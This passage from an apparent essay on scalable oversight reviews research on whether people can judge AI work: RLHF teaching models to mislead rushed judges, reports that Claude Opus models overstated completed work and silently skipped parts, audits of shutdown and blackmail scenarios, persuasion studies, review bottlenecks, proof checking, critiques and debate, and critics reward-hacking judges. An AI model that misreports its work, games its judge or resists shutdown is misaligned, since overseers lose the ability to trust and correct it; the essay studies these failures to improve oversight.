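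Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

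The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the specialised reward model, because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer either.

The second part of this reply is partly convincing. A person judging work beyond their skill resembles a reward model without access to the story. But a highly capable system would resemble a model with access to it, and Wen's original experiment withheld most of the story from both the system being trained and its judge. The corrected version gave the story to both. A closer test of a judge's limited skill would give the story to the model and hide it from the judge, to see whether training still favours true answers when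 they are available to the model.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the specialised reward model. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. Wen's human results therefore still show that people accept persuasive wrong answers when they have little time, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model produce such answers.

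### Work that looks finished

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes the behaviour of much stronger models, based mostly on his everyday work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He wrote that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. They tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially parts that a program couldn't easily check. For instance, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning this in its report.

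Greenblatt had the impression that models were improving faster at making work *look* good than at doing it, particularly where results are hard to check. Although he was an expert and was looking out for false acceptances, he often believed that a project was going well and discovered later that it wasn't.

He also gives a real example of a missing question. When he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't. The user could easily understand this honest answer, but the model gave it only when asked. Unlike the problem with the fusion generator, this one is easy to fix, because the same question suits almost any task.

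This is one researcher's experience, without a count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt notes that his use of the models is unusual, because he often leaves them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He hadn't seen them tell direct, obviously intentional lies. He guessed that the behaviour came from training on hard-to-check tasks, where a grader may reward a model for leaving out a part it would visibly have failed. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year on work like his, but thought similar ones would very likely persist where human experts often disagree about the result.

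Leike had described the same company's models much more favourably three months earlier. In *Alignment is not solved*, his main evidence is automated auditing. Researchers give an auditor model a scenario, and it tries to provoke bad behaviour in the model being tested. For example, the tested model might face a shutdown that it can prevent only by letting people come to harm. Another model then reads the record and rates the behaviour. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) behaved much better than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. Leike called the method "very imperfect" but the best available.

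Both accounts cover Opus 4.5, and both may be right. An audit of this kind is suited to finding behaviour that a reader of the record can recognise as bad, such as blackmail. Greenblatt describes reports that a reader would reject only after comparing them with the work itself. A model could become much less likely to threaten anyone and still leave unfavourable details out of its reports. The judge in an audit can also accept a misleading record, just as a person can. Greenblatt suggested that his unusual tasks explained part of the difference and that Anthropic had fitted its models too closely to its own tests. He thought that commercial incentives to understate problems might also have contributed.

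### When the system argues its own case

A judge often relies on the system's own explanation of why its work is good. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how strongly such arguments affect people. In their main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

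AI systems shifted people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

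The AI normally answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it match the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage and did no better or worse than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding a false claim persuades anyone, but they suggest that listeners rarely noticed which claims were false.

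Feeling convinced or well informed by an AI system's explanation of its work is poor evidence that the work is good. A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 74 minutes. A judge could limit the length and pace of the explanation, but an AI held to human length and speed was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Knowing the subject helped only a little, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed.

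The study doesn't show that AI systems can talk expert judges into accepting bad work. Changing one's mind about a policy is not necessarily an error, so the main results don't count false acceptances or false rejections. The participants reported their own opinions and had no work to inspect, whereas a judge can run the code, look up a source or ask a colleague, and may know that the system benefits from approval. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't measure how often a model would argue for bad work without being told to.

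The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A judge who can reconsider after some months may therefore be less vulnerable than the immediate results suggest, but approval to publish a design or release a system usually takes effect at once.

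## Where is human checking already the slowest step?

The judges in Wen's reading experiment mainly lacked time, and so do many of the people who now supervise AI systems.

### A budget for each action

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on the limits of human skill. It treats limited human time as more central, because AI systems will take many actions that people could understand but won't have time to investigate. On this view, a good oversight method gives better judgements for the same amount of human time.

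A developer with 1,000 hours of human labour to review 10,000 actions can spend six minutes on each, so a flaw that takes an hour to find will usually get through. According to the essay, this is likely to matter most for early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go unnoticed if all of a project's labour went into examining it, but very plausible that it would survive a six-minute review. Extremely subtle actions could go unnoticed either way, because understanding even one would take more labour than the project has.

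Developers could respond by collecting fewer, more expensive ratings. That works if larger models learn more from each rating. Whether they do is, according to the essay, an extremely important open question.

Reviewers can also be too slow even when they have enough capacity overall. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ changes a day, λ arrive, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly. In the standard queueing model, a change takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to completed review. If the reviewer can handle ten changes a day, that average is a fifth of a day when five arrive, one day when nine arrive, and two days when 9.5 arrive. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. The delay matters if AI agents have to wait for approval before they continue.

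One reader asked what it would mean to understand an action. The reply gave the example of an AI agent that adds a feature to a program, tests it and submits the code. A reviewer then has to decide how good the code is and whether it does harm.

### Twice the code at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this kind of review became a bottleneck. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

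The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI tools were associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests. They were surer of the direction than the size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

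Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the reported percentages to a starting count of 100 pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
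| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but about four fifths of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

The usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the company has made its review more lenient. The revert rate is also ambiguous. If d is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, and q is the chance that someone notices the fault and undoes the change, then

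revert rate = d × q

This measure stays the same if nothing has changed, but also if faults have doubled and people notice half as many of them. He and colleagues therefore checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the following two weeks, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. It may also be that much of the earlier human review found little, and that the company lost little by dropping it. Experts could help settle this by closely examining a random sample of changes, some with human review and some without.

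After their first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company reduced the queue mostly by letting work bypass human reviewers. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to less checking as well as delay, and a company that measures only its output will miss the drop in checking.

Studies of other projects disagree about delay. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all the agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because people give agents narrower tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review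 or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on code with and without traceable AI use. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

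### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code reaches users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They measured coding activity by commits, which are individual saved changes. Autocomplete tools raised activity by 40%, and the cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives different figures, 741% more code and 20% more releases, but in both accounts most of the gain disappears before release.

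Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks in the chain of production. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. For illustration, suppose the two matter equally and both start at 1. In the standard formula that economists use, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

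where A is AI effort and H is human effort. Raising A by 180% raises output by 24%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, so almost any further gain has to come from more human effort or from changing how the work is done.

Besides review, that human effort includes deciding what to build, designing it, testing it with customers and getting it running. Some of the gap may not come from a bottleneck, since a team can put more commits into each release, and developers with AI tools may start more projects they never intend to release. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Limited demand may explain that better than limited checking, because people have limited time for apps. The study is good evidence that human work limits how much software is released, but it doesn't isolate review as the cause. The evidence for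 review comes mainly from companies like the one He and colleagues studied.

### 722 manuscripts at once

In mathematics, it is easier to distinguish checking from the rest of the work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

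About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 checked manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. The two figures may describe nearly the same set, since 42% of 372 families is about 156, close to 162. All ten results OpenAI published that August came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). By October, even machine formalisation was lagging behind the production of proofs.

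OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors. It withdrew three preprints a day after release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two more, and OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own audit.

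Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. At one working week each, the 560 manuscripts that Actu Alt Plus counts as unchecked would take one expert about twelve years to read. Many experts can share the work, and some manuscripts matter more than others, but few people know enough about any one of these problems to referee a paper on it. Poor writing adds to the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

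OpenAI arranged for outside experts to help when it announced three more results on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating the check, and that OpenAI released the text and a Lean version at their request. OpenAI took a different approach to a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can check it.

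### What a proof checker certifies

A Lean check has four steps:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean, using formal definitions of every term in it.
2. They write a proof in the same language.
3. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results that it has already checked.
4. If every step passes, the theorem follows from those axioms exactly as the first step stated it.

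The kernel checks every step, including those that look routine, and would reject an argument that depended on a wrong sign. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that two different numbers can have a difference of zero, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, so formalisation still saves experts a great deal of time.

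People also have to check that the formal proof matches the written one. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September. Four weeks later, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match its written proof. In one lemma, an intermediate result used in the proof, the code assumes more about certain functions than the written version does, and so proves a weaker claim.

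This probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs. But if so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn from it are reading an argument that no computer has checked. *Unit* (2026) presents a proof checker designed to make the two versions easier to compare. It cites Hansen's team for the view that no computation can guarantee a faithful translation in general, so a person still has to check that the versions match.

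A proof checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is new or important. Scientific American reports that an earlier result from GPT-6 Astra was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Recognising the earlier ideas required someone who knew the literature.

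### Errors in the answer key

Developers usually score AI systems against answers or tests that people wrote, and mistakes in these matter more as the systems improve. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and that a system's wrong answers never match them. If the system solves half of the problems, about 5% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct, but if it solves 98%, about 71% are. Someone then has to recheck the official answers before the score can distinguish between the best systems.

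In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Verified that February, concentrating on 138 problems that models often failed. Software developers had already screened the benchmark for quality, but at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

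Strong models helped to locate these faults because their repeated failures showed where to look. When a test accepts wrong code, the model appears to have succeeded, so an audit that begins with failures will miss many of the mistakes that make a system look better than it is.

### When checking costs more than producing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. They argue that more compute and knowledge keep reducing the first, while human time and experience limit how far the second can fall. Their theory divides work into four zones:

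| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their work moves into the runaway risk zone.

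A simple formula shows why cheap production then stops helping. If each attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and a share p of attempts is good enough to use, then

cost per usable result = (g + c) / p

If an attempt costs $90 to produce and $30 to check, and half of attempts are usable, each usable result costs $240. If production became free, each usable result would cost $60, and only cheaper checking or better attempts could reduce that further.

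Catalini and colleagues warn that using work unchecked to save money can be rational for a company but harmful for everyone else. Suppose a piece of software is worth $5,000 if it works, and has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, of which the company would pay $10,000. A check that catches every fault costs $2,000. The company expects to make $2,500 with the check and $3,500 without it, so it skips the check. When the damage to others is included, the unchecked software has an expected value of minus $5,500.

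Human time may limit verification less than the theory implies. Lean has greatly reduced the human time that some checks take, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better verification tools, though they doubt that it is safe to rely on AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. Better models also raise p, so people have to check fewer attempts for each usable result. And a lot of work doesn't need thorough checking before it is used, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Demirer and colleagues' results are consistent with scarce human effort limiting the value of cheap production, but a shortage of good product ideas or customers could also explain them.

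Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because experts acquire their judgement partly through years of routine work, and companies that give that work to AI will train fewer experts. The prediction will take years to test. But if Dai is right that learning what to look for takes far more effort than designing the thing itself, companies could not quickly replace the experts they didn't train.

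## Can AI assistance help people judge harder work?

If expert reviewers are scarce and take years to train, AI systems might help them by doing part of the checking. Suppose an AI system has written a 100,000-line program, and a reviewer must decide whether it has a serious security flaw. At 200 lines an hour, reading the code would take 500 hours, and the reviewer could still miss a flaw that involves several distant parts of it. Other models could write critiques, be trained to assist with parts of the judgement, or debate each other in front of the reviewer.

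### Critiques

The simplest method is to have a second model read the program and list possible flaws, giving the location of each and explaining it. The reviewer then checks the list. If it has 40 entries and each takes half an hour to check, the reviewer needs 20 hours instead of 500. This relies on Christiano's observation that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. The reviewer learns nothing about flaws that the second model missed.

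In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of texts. According to Leike's essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, people who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws than they would have alone. Leike was surprised that the effect was so strong, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He suggested that the raters may not have been very careful, or that even a mediocre model is good at noticing random flaws.

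Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in 2024. Their critic found more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, and on naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out. They compared how well a model could tell better answers from worse with how well its critiques identified the flaws. Leike called the difference surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink as the models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise, so better critics don't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier.

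### Recursive reward modelling

Some entries on the list may be beyond the reviewer, such as a claimed weakness in the program's encryption. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains assistants for such questions:

1. People rate answers to questions that they can judge alone, such as whether a function does what its description says or whether a test would catch a particular mistake.
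2. A reward model learns from these ratings, and assistants train against it.
3. The reviewer uses the assistants to judge whole programs, and these assisted ratings train a better programming model.
4. That model helps people to judge something harder, such as an operating system, and the process repeats.

In his 2022 essay, Leike wanted people to be able to evaluate each assistant's task separately before relying on that assistant in a larger judgement. This would connect even a very difficult judgement to smaller ones that people had made themselves. The approach works only if, at every level, judging work with help is easier than producing it. Leike didn't expect that to hold indefinitely, but thought it only had to hold long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

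Mistakes can also pass from one level to the next. If the assistants all overlook the same kind of encryption flaw, people will reward programs that contain it, and the programming model trained on those rewards will then help judge the operating system. Most experiments have tested only one round of help, so they provide little evidence about how quickly such mistakes build up.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One model argues that the program is safe, another argues that it isn't, and the reviewer decides who won. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

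The defender might start by splitting the program into halves and claiming that each half is safe and that the two work safely together. The opponent attacks one of these claims, and if the claim is about one half, the defender splits that half again. After 17 rounds of halving, 100,000 lines shrink to a single line, and the reviewer only has to decide whether that line is dangerous. An opponent that knows where the flaw is can lead the reviewer to it, and a defender that lies at the start must defend a false claim at every step.

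The theoretical case for debate uses the same kind of reasoning as the earlier comparison of checking and finding. Consider statements of the form

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … φ(x₁, …, xₙ) is true

where each x is 0 or 1 and φ is a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try. In a debate, the first player chooses x₁, x₃ and so on to make the formula true, while the second chooses x₂, x₄ and so on to make it false. The judge puts their 100 choices into φ and evaluates it once. If the statement is true, the first player can win whatever the second does. If it is false, the second player can always win. Perfect play therefore reveals the right answer, although the judge has done very little work.

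Every problem in the class PSPACE can be rewritten in this form. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A fast judge alone can decide only problems that have fast solutions. With one adviser who supplies certificates, the judge can confirm the "yes" answers to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

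"No input makes this program leak passwords" is a claim about every input, and the opponent can challenge it by naming one that does. But the theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, which could take longer than the age of the universe. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final ruling, and that the question has an exact formula φ. There is no such formula for whether a reviewer ought to consider a line of code dangerous. The judge's role is also limited. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models people's decisions about when to supervise an AI agent, contrasts its active human player with the passive judge in debate.

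### When nobody can point to the mistake

Debaters that cannot find the best move face the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of these must be false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to show where.

Leike's essay explains this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast statistical test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't produce a divisor. The dishonest debater then splits the possible divisors into two halves and claims that neither half contains an actual divisor. The honest debater has to say which claim is false and can only guess. Narrowing the search to a single number takes about 1,000 halvings,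 so the chance of guessing right every time is about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Leike replied that recursive reward modelling can handle this example, because an assistant can explain how the statistical test works and people can accept its result as evidence. He saw a deeper problem in cases where a model has a reliable intuition that it can't explain or support. If a model writes code that depends on such an intuition, an assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and people should discard the code. This guards against a deceptive model but also throws away good work. Leike thought it unclear how often this would happen in practice.

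Another example in his essay is a system that predicts biological processes very accurately but can't explain its predictions. It might design a safe and effective drug, but even people with equally capable assistants couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without trying it on patients. A trial could still miss side effects that take many years to appear.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to locate the mistake:

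1. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.
4. The process repeats until the claim is small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose one of the program's 1,000 modules is flawed and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each module a 99.9% chance of being safe. The prover can't easily show that any of these estimates is wrong, but together they imply one flawed module on average, so the prover has failed to show that the program is safe.

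The same rule makes some true claims harder to defend. Even if the program is safe, an honest prover can't win with an argument that fails as soon as anyone doubts each module by 0.1%. The paper therefore assumes that the prover has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments.

### Do debates help human judges?

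The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, so it may not carry over to tasks like code review, where the judge can read the code. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate usually did better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer. But when the judge already had all the information, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

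Two newer trials tested whether debate can correct people who start with the wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims in 896 sessions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten little-known topics in science and technology and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about their topic. Both teams compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time.

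| Trial | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The larger improvement was a rise from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92, so the final accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way and might be no better than a coin toss. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, and it occurred in both trials. Among judges with mainstream views in the trial by Rahman and colleagues, debate also turned right answers into wrong ones less often, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% with a single adviser.

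Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's verdicts. When they weighted votes by how confident people were, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made after a debate with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of the total. A developer could use those judgements and send the rest for closer review.

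Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side to use a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the evidence in the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and on average the tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed at least one AI judge's mind, so those in an ordinary debate might be less effective. But they didn't train a model to find the tricks that work best on people, and repeated training against human verdicts might produce such tricks.

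The judges in that trial were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the trial used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves might explain it. A firmer finding is that judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. If the link is causal, debaters could help by pointing judges to things they can check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

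### Would it be better just to trust the model?

A reviewer can easily improve on an adviser who is wrong half the time. But real AI systems are often right, and a reviewer who knows this can do fairly well by accepting everything. To be useful for oversight, assistance has to help reviewers do better than that, especially when the system is wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. In the first study, 192 people answered 55% correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. Some participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but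 the overall difference, 73% against 69%, could have been due to chance.

The second study gave people much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question, or up to roughly 1,700 hours in total. Everyone saw the model's answer, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Neither group did better than the model. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

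These results cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data on factual questions, they found that people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the chatbot's. This strategy combines two sources of knowledge well, but it stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question that the person can.

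In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much people still contribute. They used 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

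The researchers then gave people help from a model. In one version, people saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a model split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people who saw the three candidates were right only 20.6% of the time, down from 36.7% without help. With the smaller questions, accuracy on questions another model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

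People copied the model's mistakes more often. Without help, they could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions, but with the three candidates this fell to about 7%. As a result, even a perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's answers and people's would have scored about 72% instead of 78%. For overseeing AI, this loss matters more than the nearly unchanged average, because people are there to catch the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the fall.

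Offering people a list of alternatives didn't prevent the problem. When the model's first choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, people who chose from the list rarely picked the right answer. On a set of questions about lying, they picked it 11% of the time. The researchers suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. The reviewer of the program would then read the suspicious function before the model's opinion of it.

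### Training a model with a critic

The human trials test whether help improves a single judgement. During training, a system is also optimised against the judge, and a judge that works well at first may stop working. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training.

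Without a critic, the model over-optimised the judge's verdicts, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the right answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. The improvement in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is useful when developers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

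To get this result, Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Debate had moved the over-optimisation from the solutions to the critiques. The researchers think this probably happens by default, and note that a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

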